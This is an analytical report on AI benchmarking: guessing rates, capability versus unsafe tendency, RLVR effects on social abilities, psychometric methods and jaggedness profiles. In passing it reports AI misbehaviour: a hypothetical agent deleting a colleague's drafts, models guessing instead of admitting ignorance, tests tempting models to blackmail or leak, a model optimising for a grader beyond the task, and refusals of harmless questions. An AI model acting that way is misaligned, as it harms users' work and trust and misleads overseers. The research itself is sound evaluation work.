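Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 are one point apart on the index, but Claude's rate is more than four times Gemini's. Less capable models can also have low rates. LFM3-1.7B, with only 1.7 billion parameters, has a rate of 8%. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate also varies with the effort setting, from 4% at medium effort to 11% at high effort.

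The two columns overlap slightly, because avoiding wrong guesses makes up 5% of the index. If the index simply adds this component as a percentage, a model that cut its rate of wrong guesses from 59% to 4% would gain less than three points.

A model can have a high rate and still give users few wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is 57% of those it does not get right. A model that knew 40% of the answers and guessed wrongly on 20% of the rest would also be wrong 12% of the time, but it would be much more likely to admit when it did not know.

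RLVR may be one reason models guess often. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 20% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.2, while admitting ignorance earns 0. A penalty of 1 for wrong answers would make that guess's expected reward 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so declining would be better. No published comparison shows that this explains the differences in the table, because developers do not disclose enough about their training.

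### A tendency or a gap in ability?

A capable model can behave unsafely because it has an unsafe tendency that is independent of its ability, such as a willingness to help with fraud. It can also behave unsafely because it lacks a particular ability that it needs to behave safely.

Suppose someone asks an AI agent to clean up a shared folder, meaning remove the duplicate files. The agent writes a program that runs without errors but also deletes a colleague's unfinished drafts. If the agent knew that nobody wanted this but went ahead to complete the task, it has an unsafe tendency. If it didn't realise that the drafts mattered to anyone, it has strong programming skills and a weak grasp of people's intentions. Better social understanding might fix the second problem but would not fix the first.

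#### Tendencies that capability does not predict

The clearest evidence of a tendency independent of general capability comes from agents that operate phones. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tested eight models on ordinary tasks and on moments when an action could be unsafe. It also recorded whether a model produced any relevant action, since an agent that gets stuck may avoid harm by accident.

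| Model | Ordinary phone tasks | Safe choices when it took a relevant action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.0% | 88.0% |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 52.8% | 31.4% |

The two models were equally good at ordinary tasks, but one was far more likely to choose safely. Across all eight models, general performance correlated at 0.91 with producing a relevant action but only 0.24 with choosing the safe one. Eight models are too few to estimate the second correlation well, but the gap in safety between the first two is too large to dismiss. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests for unsafe tendencies in areas such as cybersecurity, found a similarly weak correlation, about 0.10, between safety and ratings based on people's preferences.

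Some benchmarks do not separate safety from inability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on three tests of agent safety. Llama-3.1-8B had the best score on AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks and measures how much of each task they complete. But it was close to chance at recognising unsafe behaviour in records of other agents' actions. It may have scored well on AgentHarm partly because it was too weak to finish the tasks. Mistral-Large was much better at recognising unsafe behaviour but had one of the two lowest AgentHarm scores.

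Correlations of this kind also depend on which models researchers choose. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models behaved worse in fictional scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone or leak information, with a correlation of −0.44 among 21 models. The correlation was only about −0.16 among 40 models. Scores on two of the safety tests also appeared to trade off, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, but this pattern disappeared among 18.

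#### Gaps in ability that make a model less safe

Some unsafe behaviour also seems to come from limited ability. *LPS-Bench* (2026) gave computer-use agents long tasks in which harm could come from careless planning or from a user's manipulation. Models that followed instructions better were generally safer, even after the researchers excluded tasks that the agent had failed to carry out. Some failures came from relying on unchecked assumptions, which a more capable agent might avoid even if it were just as willing to cause harm. Similarly, some answers on BBQ that look prejudiced may come from losing track of the people in the question.

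*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) comes closer than either result to showing that a model can be excellent at programming and unsafe because it misunderstands people. It scored 15 models on how well they understood real-life situations, what tone they used and how well they avoided physical and social harm. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest capability score by 0.54 points, but avoided harm only slightly better than Kimi-K2.6, whose capability score was 1.06 points lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability, but its average score for avoiding harm was slightly lower.

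Social harm was the lowest of the six scores for 11 of the 15 models. These models may have failed to foresee how their advice would affect someone's relationships or standing, or they may have foreseen it and put the user's request first. The scores are consistent with either explanation. The low marks for avoiding harm may also partly reflect a stricter marking scheme.

The theory of mind results described earlier have the opposite limitation, because they show a weakness in capability but not whether it led to harm. On SimpleToM, Llama-3.1-8B almost always identified what a character knew but usually failed to predict what the character would do. A model with this weakness could easily misjudge how someone would react to its actions.

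For the leading models of late 2026, the case rests mostly on argument. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz contends in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what a user wanted. He describes this as high intelligence with low wisdom, and reports that user feedback has been mostly negative. He also thinks the model is good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which often leads it to go beyond the task.

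A model may fail to do what the user wants because it cannot infer what that is, which is a gap in ability, or because it knows but works towards a grader's approval instead, which is an unsafe tendency. Researchers could begin to separate the two by asking the model, in a fresh conversation, what the user probably wanted. A wrong answer would suggest a gap in ability. A right answer would make an unsafe tendency more likely, although a model can also understand a request when asked about it directly and fail to keep track of it during a long task.

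## How to test whether a general score hides an effect of reasoning training

To test whether a general score hides an effect of RLVR on social abilities, researchers could compare many models before and after the training and check whether the gap between formal abilities (mathematics and code) and social ones (theory of mind, stories and literature) changes. Nobody seems to have published such a study. Suitable models and test questions are mostly public, but published scores have too many gaps, so researchers would have to run most of the tests themselves. A bigger obstacle is finding enough models that do not come from the same few base models.

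### Choosing the models

Each pair should have one checkpoint from just before RLVR and one from just after. Some developers publish both, as with the Tülu 3 and OLMo-3 models that Kou and colleagues tested. Researchers can also create pairs by running the same RLVR recipe on different starting models, as Cheng and colleagues did with Qwen and Gemma.

Comparisons of one model with its thinking mode on and off need to be analyzed separately, because they measure the effect of written reasoning, not of training. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) similarly compares the two modes in three Claude models and Qwen3-32B but leaves out OLMo 3.1, because its Think and Instruct versions have different parameters. Mixing the two kinds of comparison could be very misleading, since reasoning can change a score substantially without any difference in training. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility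 in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted letters correctly 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% of the time with a lot of it.

Both checkpoints in a pair should answer the same questions. In the letter-counting test, accuracy without reasoning was only 53% on the hardest of the five questions, so the researchers compared results question by question. Otherwise, differences in difficulty could have obscured the effect of reasoning.

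### Choosing the tests

The study needs at least three tests of each ability. Three tests give three correlations, enough to estimate three loadings, and if one test works differently after RLVR, two remain. The table shows a possible set of tests, mostly from earlier sections. HumanEval and MBPP+ are collections of short programming tasks.

| Ability | Tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AIME 2025, MATH500, OMEGA | Models may have seen some questions in training |
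| Code | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval, MBPP+ | The last two are easy for strong models |
| Theory of mind | HopToM, OpenToM, ToMATO | Some ToMATO answers are debatable |
| Story comprehension | Flawed Fictions (with location), SagaScale (supplied passages), MuSR's murder mysteries | The supplied passages often lack the answer |
| Literary interpretation | LALA's literature questions, KRISTEVA, missing quotations from criticism | A good reading may differ from the official answer |
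| Safety (refusal strictness) | HarmBench's direct requests, SORRY-Bench, OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | A higher score is not always better |

The test also needs enough questions for each ability. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, estimated 35 narrow mathematical abilities for 41 models. The estimates that poorly matched the models' actual accuracy were consistently based on fewer than ten questions.

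The questions must also be hard enough to leave room for change. According to *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), 67 of 77 models scored above 95% on a safety test called Anthropic Red Team. RLVR could hardly raise scores that high.

Using the same number of tests for each ability keeps any one ability from dominating the general factor. Without that balance, one group of questions can dominate the overall score, as in MMLU, a test of academic knowledge in which 78% of the 14,042 questions are outside science and mathematics. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) found that 92% of the top 50 models on the whole test were also in the top 50 on those questions, compared with 78% for the science and mathematics questions. Much of the lower overlap arises because a smaller set of questions gives a noisier ranking.

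### What public scores lack

Four public collections could supply some of the scores. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gathers results from leaderboards, papers and test logs into one format. *Position* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces OpenEval, which stores models' answers to individual questions. The other two are the data Epoch AI uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index and the safety results that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected.

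| Collection | What it contains | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Every Eval Ever | 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks | Most combinations of model and benchmark, and most test settings |
| OpenEval | More than 8 million answers and scores on 64 datasets | Results for many combinations of model and dataset |
| Epoch AI | General scores, plus separate scores for mathematics, software and cybersecurity | Separate scores for social abilities |
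| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | Answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks | Answers longer than 1,024 tokens |

Every Eval Ever had just over 200,000 results in May 2026, but a complete table of its models and benchmarks would have about 50 million cells. Even if every result filled a different cell, the table would be only about 0.4% full.

Scores from different sources may not be comparable either. Batzner and colleagues cite two published MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B, 63.7 and 48.8, which differ because the testers used different software. That gap is larger than most of the effects of RLVR described earlier. On average across the collection's 31 data formats, only 23% of records state the output limit, so researchers often cannot tell whether the limit cut a reasoning model off before it finished.

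A few comparisons in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data, such as the one between the instruct and thinking versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, are weak tests of the effect of reasoning training. The two versions were trained separately, and a limit of 1,024 tokens could easily cut off the thinking version's output.

### The analysis, step by step

1. Choose a reference group of models that are not in any of the pairs, with no more than one from each family. Rescale each test so that this group has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
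2. Fit one general factor to the reference group's scores on the capability tests, leaving out the safety tests.
3. Estimate each checkpoint's level on the general factor, then subtract the score that this level predicts on each test. What remains is the residual.
4. Average the residuals for the formal tests and for the social tests. The first average minus the second is the checkpoint's gap.
5. Subtract the gap before RLVR from the gap after it, and test whether the average change across pairs differs from zero.

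Suppose a model gains 0.80 standard deviations on each of six formal tests (mathematics and code) and does not change on any of nine social tests. If each formal test has a loading of 0.9 on the general factor and each social test has a loading of 0.7, the best-fitting estimate of the model's general level rises by 0.47.

| | Formal tests | Social tests |
|---|---|---|
| Actual change | +0.80 | 0.00 |
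| Change predicted by the general factor | +0.42 | +0.33 |
| Change in the residual | +0.38 | −0.33 |

The gap widens by 0.71. The social residual falls even though the model does as well on the social tests as before, so researchers need to check the social scores themselves before concluding from a falling residual that RLVR has damaged an ability.

Evaluators still need the general factor because it shows how much the gap between formal and social scores would change from a shift in the model's general level alone. If that level rose by 0.5 and nothing else changed, formal scores would rise by 0.45 and social scores by 0.35. The plain formal score would gain 0.10 on the social score, but the residuals would not change. Comparing checkpoints within a pair also rules out differences in model size as an explanation.

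This analysis is still needed when abilities are highly correlated across models. Paquin and Jain estimated a correlation of 0.965 between models' ability on MMLU's science and mathematics questions and their ability on the rest. The two abilities were nearly equal for most models, and the gap between them had a standard deviation of 0.19. But for Qwen2-72B, which they describe as tuned for reasoning, ability was 0.88 higher on science and mathematics than on the rest.

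Multidimensional item response theory could in principle replace the first four steps, but it needs a lot of data. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026), a two-dimensional version did not reach stable estimates for 13 of 14 small benchmarks.

### Measurement invariance

The analysis assumes that a test relates to ability in the same way before and after RLVR. This property is called measurement invariance. In the factor model, a model's score on a test is

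*x* = *ν* + *λf* + *e*

where *f* is its ability, *λ* the loading and *e* the unique part. The new term, *ν*, is the intercept, which is the score expected from a model of average ability. Researchers usually test three levels of invariance, each stricter than the last.

| Level | What must stay the same | How RLVR could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which tests belong to which ability | Scores on a story test come to depend mainly on mathematical ability |
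| Metric | The loadings as well | Longer working helps only the models that were already good at tracking beliefs |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | An output limit costs every reasoning model ten points on one test |

To test each level, researchers fit the factor model to both groups, force the loadings and then the intercepts to be equal across groups, and check how much worse the model fits. *Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025), a study of people's water and energy use, accepts a level if each of three measures of fit changes by no more than 0.01. Comparing average abilities requires scalar invariance, and *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that direct comparisons between groups cannot be interpreted without it.

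Most published work on invariance compares language models with people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Dorner and colleagues, who gave a human personality questionnaire to three language models. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. Their answers also did not group into the expected five traits, so the questionnaire failed even at the configural level.

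### Differential item functioning

Invariance can also fail for a single question. Differential item functioning (DIF) means that two groups with the same ability have different chances of answering a question correctly. Suppose a theory of mind test includes this question: *Leo tells Ana that some of the guests have left. Does Ana think that anyone is still at the party?*

The expected answer is yes. A reasoning model might instead take "some" literally, as many did in Kou and colleagues' tests, and answer that Ana cannot tell. In this invented example, the researchers sort 60 models into two bands by their scores on other belief questions.

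| Ability band | Non-reasoning models correct | Reasoning models correct |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 8 of 20 (40%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Higher | 8 of 10 (80%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| All | 16 of 30 (53%) | 16 of 30 (53%) |

The overall results are identical, but non-reasoning models do better within each band. When the bands are combined using the Mantel–Haenszel method, a non-reasoning model's odds of a correct answer are about 2.2 times those of a reasoning model. The question therefore puts reasoning models at a disadvantage unrelated to how well they track beliefs.

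Studies have found DIF between language models from different developers and from different model families. Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on HarmBench. When they matched models on their overall tendency to refuse, 13 of 398 questions showed DIF. When they matched models separately for direct requests, requests with a longer context and copyright requests, only one question did. Most of the apparent DIF may therefore have come from treating three tendencies as one, although the narrower matching could also have hidden real differences between the developers' models.

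The same study shows that two groups of models can differ in average score without any DIF. Closed models averaged 0.776 on HarmBench and open models averaged 0.507, yet no question showed DIF between the two groups.

Paquin and Jain found far more DIF on MMLU. With Llama models as the reference group, between 30% and 45% of the questions showed moderate or large DIF for the Mixtral, Solar and Yi families. If families can differ this much, a study that compared reasoning models from one family with non-reasoning models from another could easily mistake a family difference for an effect of reasoning.

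No published study seems to have tested for differential item functioning (DIF) between reasoning and non-reasoning models. Leaderboards often do not record which models had reasoning training, but *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) suggests methods that look for groups of models using only their answers.

Matching models by ability requires anchors, which are questions that work the same way for both groups. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) used the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. A similar method could work here. But if RLVR made every belief question harder for a reason unrelated to belief, such as an output limit, no question would stand out and the models would simply seem less able. DIF analysis therefore cannot replace careful control of the test conditions.

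### How many pairs?

The number of pairs depends on how much the change in the gap varies from one pair to another, which nobody has measured. As an illustration, suppose that these changes have a standard deviation of 0.7 and that researchers want to detect an average change of 0.35. If models' scores on a typical test have a standard deviation of 15 points, that is a change of about five points. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of pairs is

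*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.7 / 0.35)² ≈ 31.4

so the study would need about 32 independent pairs. Detecting a change half as large would take about 126.

Pairs built on the same base model are not independent. They share pretraining data, and so probably many strengths and weaknesses, and they may respond to RLVR in similar ways. If the 32 pairs came from eight base models, with four pairs each, and the changes within each group correlated at 0.5, the study would provide only about as much information as 13 independent pairs.

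32 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 12.8

A shortage of independent models could severely limit the study. Paquin and Jain's data had 1,000 leaderboard entries, but only 869 distinct checkpoints and 50 combinations of base family and size. Different sizes within a family usually share training data too, so there are even fewer independent models. With ten independent base models, researchers could reliably detect only changes of about 0.62 or more. They could average each family's results before testing, so that each family counts only once.

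### Which results would count

Before running the tests, researchers should decide what size of change is too small to matter, such as anything below 0.35 standard deviations. They could then use the 95% confidence interval for the average change in social scores as follows.

| Change in social scores | Change in the gap | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Interval entirely above zero | Any | Improvement |
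| Interval entirely below zero | Any | Erosion |
| Interval includes zero and stays within ±0.35 | Wider | No meaningful change in social ability, but a general score hides an uneven gain |
| Interval includes zero and stays within ±0.35 | Within ±0.35 | No meaningful change in either |
| Interval includes zero and extends beyond ±0.35 | Any | Inconclusive |

A statistically non-significant result does not show that nothing changed. With 32 independent pairs and a standard deviation of 0.7, the interval extends about 0.25 either side of the average, so an average close to zero would rule out a change of 0.35. With ten pairs, the interval would be too wide to rule out a change of that size.

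Researchers should repeat the analysis separately for theory of mind, stories and literature, because a gain in one could cancel a loss in another. A change in one test is weak evidence about an ability if the other two tests do not change in the same direction. They can then check whether pairs with a larger loss in social ability also show a larger change on the safety tests.

### Ruling out other explanations

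**Cut-off answers.** Researchers should give both checkpoints a generous output limit and record how many answers reach it. Suppose a model scores 60% before RLVR and 55% after, with 10% of the later answers unfinished and marked wrong. If the model would have got all of those right, its score would have been 65%, so it could have become either worse or better. Testing software can also cause empty answers. Batzner and colleagues found official records of Pythia models scoring zero on a reasoning test because their answers were blank. When the researchers ran the models themselves, the models gave answers and had low but nonzero scores.

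**Format changes.** RLVR can raise a score just by teaching a model to put its answer in a box, so researchers should grade whether an answer is correct separately from whether it is in the right format. They can also train a third copy of each model with a reward for format alone. If this copy improves as much as the RLVR copy, the gain probably does not come from better reasoning.

A habit of choosing certain answers can also look like an ability. Jiang and colleagues analysed a deduction test with questions such as which animal Emily is afraid of. The questions fell into three clusters by correct answer, such as "wolf" or "mouse", which suggests that models differed partly in which animals they tended to choose. Theory of mind tests should therefore include equal numbers of questions about correct and mistaken beliefs.

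**Questions seen in training.** Both checkpoints in a pair memorised the same material in pretraining, but RLVR may make a model better at recalling it, and the RLVR problems may include test questions. Researchers can write new questions after both checkpoints have finished training, then compare the change in score on these with the change on the old ones. A gain that appears only on the old questions probably comes from memory. For literature, the texts should be new as well, because a model's training data may include many critics' writing on *Othello*.

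## Reporting a profile instead of a single score

A profile of separate scores is more useful than a single score for deciding whether a model suits a particular job or poses a particular risk. A single score is usually better for following overall progress, because it is less noisy and easier to compare over time. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed profiles that show how far a model's score is from the human average on each test. Another method, ADeLe, rates how much of each ability a question requires and works out a model's abilities from the questions it gets right. Neither method has yet produced good measurements of social or literary ability.

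### The jaggedness index

For each test, Morris and colleagues take a model's score *x*, subtract the human average *μ*, and divide by the human standard deviation *σ*.

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

They then cap *z* in both directions, for example at 3 and −3, so that one extreme result does not outweigh the others. The capped values form the model's jaggedness profile, and their standard deviation is its jaggedness index. A model with the same *z* on every test has an index of 0, however far above or below people it scores.

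Their worked example compares two Gemini models on AIME 2025, which has 15 questions, and on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-1.

| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 score | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| ARC-AGI-1 score | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | 75% |
| *z* for mathematics | | | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| *z* for visual puzzles | | | −1.02 | 0.47 |
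| Average *z* | | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With only two tests, the index is half the gap between the scores. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gap is about 3.01, which gives an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro improved on both tests but much more on the puzzles, so its index is lower.

Morris and colleagues use these figures to illustrate the method, and two tests are far too few to describe a model. Even a model with perfect scores on both would have an index of 0.47, because a perfect score is 2.50 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics but only 1.57 above it on the puzzles.

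The index also depends on whose average the models are compared with. People who take AIME are strong school mathematicians, while the puzzle scores come from a much broader group. Most adults would score close to zero on AIME, so comparing the models with them would raise both to the limit of 3 in mathematics and change the indices to about 2.01 and 1.27.

Capping the values hides how large a strength is. A model 3 standard deviations above people at reading stories and 10 above them at breaking into computers would have the same capped value for both. If its scores on every other test also exceeded the cap, its index would be 0, and its profile would look perfectly smooth.

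The index also does not record which ability is weak. A model at +2 in mathematics and −1 in social reasoning has the same index as one with those scores reversed. A rise in the index does not necessarily mean that any ability has got worse. If RLVR raised the first model's mathematics score by one standard deviation and changed nothing else, its index would rise from 1.5 to 2. A model could also become "smoother" by losing its best ability. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the index loses detail, and they propose reporting it alongside the profile.

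The choice of categories for a profile depends on its readers. Morris and colleagues suggest cognitive abilities for researchers, practical skills for users and companies, and measures of economic use for policymakers. Theories of human cognition give a manageable ten to twenty categories, but a high score on "memory" may be weak evidence that a model can do a job. Lists of practical skills are easier to interpret but can be enormous, and one European list has about 14,000 skills.

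### How ADeLe rates questions and models

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) introduced ADeLe, a method with 18 scales that run from 0 to 5 and above. Eleven cover abilities such as attention, comprehension, logical reasoning and "mind modelling", which includes theory of mind. Five cover areas of knowledge, and the last two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes.

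The method begins by rating each question on every scale. A story about someone who does not know that an object has moved might be level 4 for mind modelling and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. On a sample of questions, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people, averaging 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement.

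A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it gets half the questions right. The researchers estimate it using only questions whose demand on that scale is at least as high as their demand on any other. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. Repeating the 699 level 5 science questions 500 times each would lower its average science score from 62% to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

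This helps explain why tests of the same subject can give very different results. A distilled 14-billion-parameter version of R1 scored 61.8% on the easy half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, and 13.3% on the hard half. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues show that the reasoning demands rise from mostly level 3 in the easy half to mostly level 4 in the hard half. The model's ability lies around these levels, so a small increase in difficulty causes a large drop in its score.

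Unlike factor analysis, ADeLe does not need scores from other models. The ADeLe Team pointed out in a 2026 statement that factor analysis cannot find an ability that every model has, or that every model lacks, because the models do not differ in it. A profile based on fixed scales can still record such an ability, but it can only include the abilities its designers chose, and literary interpretation has no scale of its own.

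#### How well the ratings predict success

Zhou and colleagues tested the scales by predicting which questions each of 15 models would answer correctly. They trained a separate statistical classifier on each model's results, using the 18 ratings and a measure of how easy a question is to guess. They measured accuracy with AUROC, the chance that the classifier ranks a question the model gets right above one it gets wrong. Random predictions would score 0.5.

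| Questions to predict | ADeLe's ratings | One rating of overall difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.70 |

A language model that the researchers had fine-tuned to make the same predictions matched ADeLe on familiar tasks, but its score fell to 0.79 on new tasks, and it did much worse on new benchmarks. ADeLe's advantage is therefore greatest when the new questions are least like the past ones. However, its predictions for new benchmarks were weaker for reasoning models. When DeepSeek-V3 supplied the ratings, ADeLe's predictions scored 0.80 for GPT-4o but only 0.67 for the reasoning model o1.

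Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an announcement of the *Nature* paper, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o perform on new tasks. The figure seems to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88, which applies to new questions from familiar tasks and is not a percentage of correct predictions.

#### What the profiles show about reasoning models

The reasoning models were better at logic and mathematics, as expected, but also at identifying relevant information and mind modelling. On the mind-modelling scale, other models generally levelled off around level 4, while some reasoning models still answered harder questions. Even a distilled model with 7 billion parameters showed the advantage.

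This is weak evidence that reasoning training improves social understanding. The mind-modelling results come from only about 300 questions, with 13 at level 5, where the difference matters most. Some of those questions also test logic. In one that both GPT-4o and the human raters put at level 5, a celebrity faces damaging gossip. If she stays silent, the public will believe it, and if she denies it, it will spread further. A model has to choose what must follow, and it can work out, without considering anyone's state of mind, that she cannot stop the damage.

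The comparison does not isolate the effect of RLVR either. Four of the six reasoning models were distilled from R1, so they learned to reason by imitation, and the other two were OpenAI models that may differ from GPT-4o in many ways.

### Adding reliability to the profile

An ability score does not show whether a model succeeds every time. On *Humanity's First Exam*, described in the first section, the five best models scored 96% to 98% on one try. Kelly and colleagues used a stricter measure that requires 16 correct answers across four similar questions, and the same models averaged 86% on it.

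Small error rates add up quickly over 16 answers. If a model were right 99% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all 16 right in only 85% of cases.

0.99¹⁶ ≈ 0.85

Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure. Refusals to answer harmless questions accounted for 4.4 of those points. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it sometimes got right. Asking each question several times and taking the most common answer might help with the questions a model sometimes gets right, but not with those it always gets wrong.

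Reliability also varies by subject. The table shows the percentage of question groups in which two models got all 16 answers right.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 49.7 | 44.7 |
| Mathematics and algorithms | 70.8 | 69.6 |
| Reasoning and language | 81.5 | 48.5 |
| Space and position | 33.4 | 34.6 |
| Vision | 30.5 | 29.2 |

The overall scores differ by only five points, and almost all of that difference comes from the reasoning and language category. This matters to someone choosing a model to work with text, although the gap is uncertain because the category has only 18 groups of questions.

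The amount of reasoning can change the shape of a profile as well as its level. At low effort, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 55.1% on mathematics and algorithms and 66.8% on vision. At high effort, it scored 97.5% and 69.9%. A profile needs to include the effort setting, because the same model can be relatively weak at mathematics in one setting and very strong in another.

### The case for a single score

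The best argument for a single score is that it is less noisy. In *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra's overall score has a margin of error of ±4.3 points. Its reasoning and language score is 88.9%, but the true value could be anywhere from 72% to 100%. The nine best models score between 74% and 89% in that category, so their exact order in it means little.

Profiles also give random variation more chances to look like a pattern. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tests 21 visual abilities. GPT-6 Astra came first outright in 11 and tied for first in three, while Qwen-3.8-Max beat it on colour perception and some other abilities. Some of these differences are probably real, but with 21 rankings, chance alone would probably change the leader in a few. A developer could also advertise whichever of the 21 scores looked best, which is harder to do with one agreed number.

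A single score often predicts well too. Benchmark scores predicted from the Epoch Capabilities Index closely match models' actual scores. For individual questions, one rating of overall difficulty provided about two-thirds of ADeLe's improvement over random predictions on familiar tasks, and about four-fifths on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues also found that six of their scales predicted almost as well as all 18, so a useful profile could be short.

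One number is also easier to follow over time. The research organisation METR measures models by a "time horizon", based on how long tasks take people, and the ADeLe Team think this measure is popular largely because it is simple. They object that one dimension explains too little, and that the scale of an index such as Epoch AI's shifts as new models and benchmarks are added. Their own scales should be more stable, but ADeLe's first version covers only text, and much stronger models have appeared since they designed it.

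Even so, good prediction on average can coexist with serious errors about an ability that few benchmarks test, such as understanding a novel.

### Why the average may not match the user's experience

The economist Joshua Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, explains the problem by comparing a model to a bridge. The pylons are tasks the model has mastered, and the planks between them sag more over wider gaps. Suppose half the gaps are 2 metres wide and half are 8 metres. The average gap is 5 metres, but a person walking across spends 20% of the distance on short gaps and 80% on long ones.

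0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

The average of 5 metres would mislead someone who can tolerate gaps of up to 6. Doubling the number of pylons halves every gap, but the longer gaps still make up 80% of the walker's distance. Similarly, a model can improve and still be just as uneven. Users who know where the gaps are can rely on the model only where it is safe.

The bridge is a hypothetical example, not a measurement of any real model. The result depends on the user's tasks falling evenly along the bridge. A benchmark that sampled tasks the same way would also give 6.8, and users who learn to avoid the weak areas may do better than the average suggests.

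In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), Gans applies the idea to organisations. A model does worse in use than on a benchmark when an organisation mostly needs tasks the model handles badly. Gans concludes that developers should publish a score for each task category so that organisations can weight the scores by their own use.

Suppose two models have the same average score on a benchmark that gives equal weight to programming and reading manuscripts. Programming makes up 80% of a software company's use, and reading manuscripts makes up 80% of a publisher's.

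| | Programming | Manuscripts | Benchmark average | Software company | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 55 | 75 | 87 | 63 |
| Model B | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

The software company should choose Model A and the publisher should choose Model B, but neither could tell this from the benchmark average. The calculation works only if the category scores are reliable and the categories match the work. For example, a high "manuscripts" score on tests of fact-finding would not help a publisher who needed judgements about style.

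### What would change in safety assessment

**Capability thresholds.** Developers' safety frameworks already set thresholds for particular dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Morris and colleagues argue that a profile would add the planning and reasoning abilities a model needs to use dangerous knowledge in a complex attack. A model with one extreme strength may be unable to carry out a long plan alone. But if that strength is programming and the model is poor at understanding context, it could cause accidents, like the agent in an earlier section that deleted a colleague's drafts. The jaggedness index cannot distinguish these cases, so it would make a poor threshold by itself.

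A developer could also use a profile to set minimum scores, for instance by requiring an agent to infer users' intentions reliably before it can delete files. These minimums need a different measure of success from thresholds for dangerous abilities. One success in 16 attempts may be enough to make an ability dangerous, because an attacker can try many times, but an agent with access to important files has to behave safely every time.

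**Choice of tests.** Ratings of what questions demand can reveal gaps in a set of safety tests. Zhou and colleagues found that most of the benchmarks in their collection required no mind modelling. The ADeLe Team found that nine of the 14 benchmarks they examined did not adequately measure any of the abilities their designers had claimed. Labels alone can hide such gaps. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) sorted 635 benchmarks into 18 categories using a language model that was given only their names. The model put EQ-Bench, which tests emotional intelligence in creative writing, under commonsense reasoning, and the researchers later flagged that choice for review.

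Ability tests also don't measure tendencies, such as refusing too often or guessing instead of admitting ignorance, so these need separate scores. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses ADeLe's ratings in work on measuring such tendencies.

**Warnings to users.** People cannot easily guess a model's weaknesses from what they find hard themselves. Across 19 types of question, Kelly and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, but easily counted objects, which the models often got wrong. A user who sees a model solve a difficult problem may therefore trust it too much on an easy one.

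Morris and colleagues suggest publishing profiles in the documents that accompany a model, or having the model recommend another model when a request falls in an area where it is weak. They accept that this information might confuse people. A specific warning, such as "this model often misjudges what characters in a story know", would probably help most users more than a jaggedness index of 1.5. Users would also need to know whether the weakness remains when the model has more time to reason.
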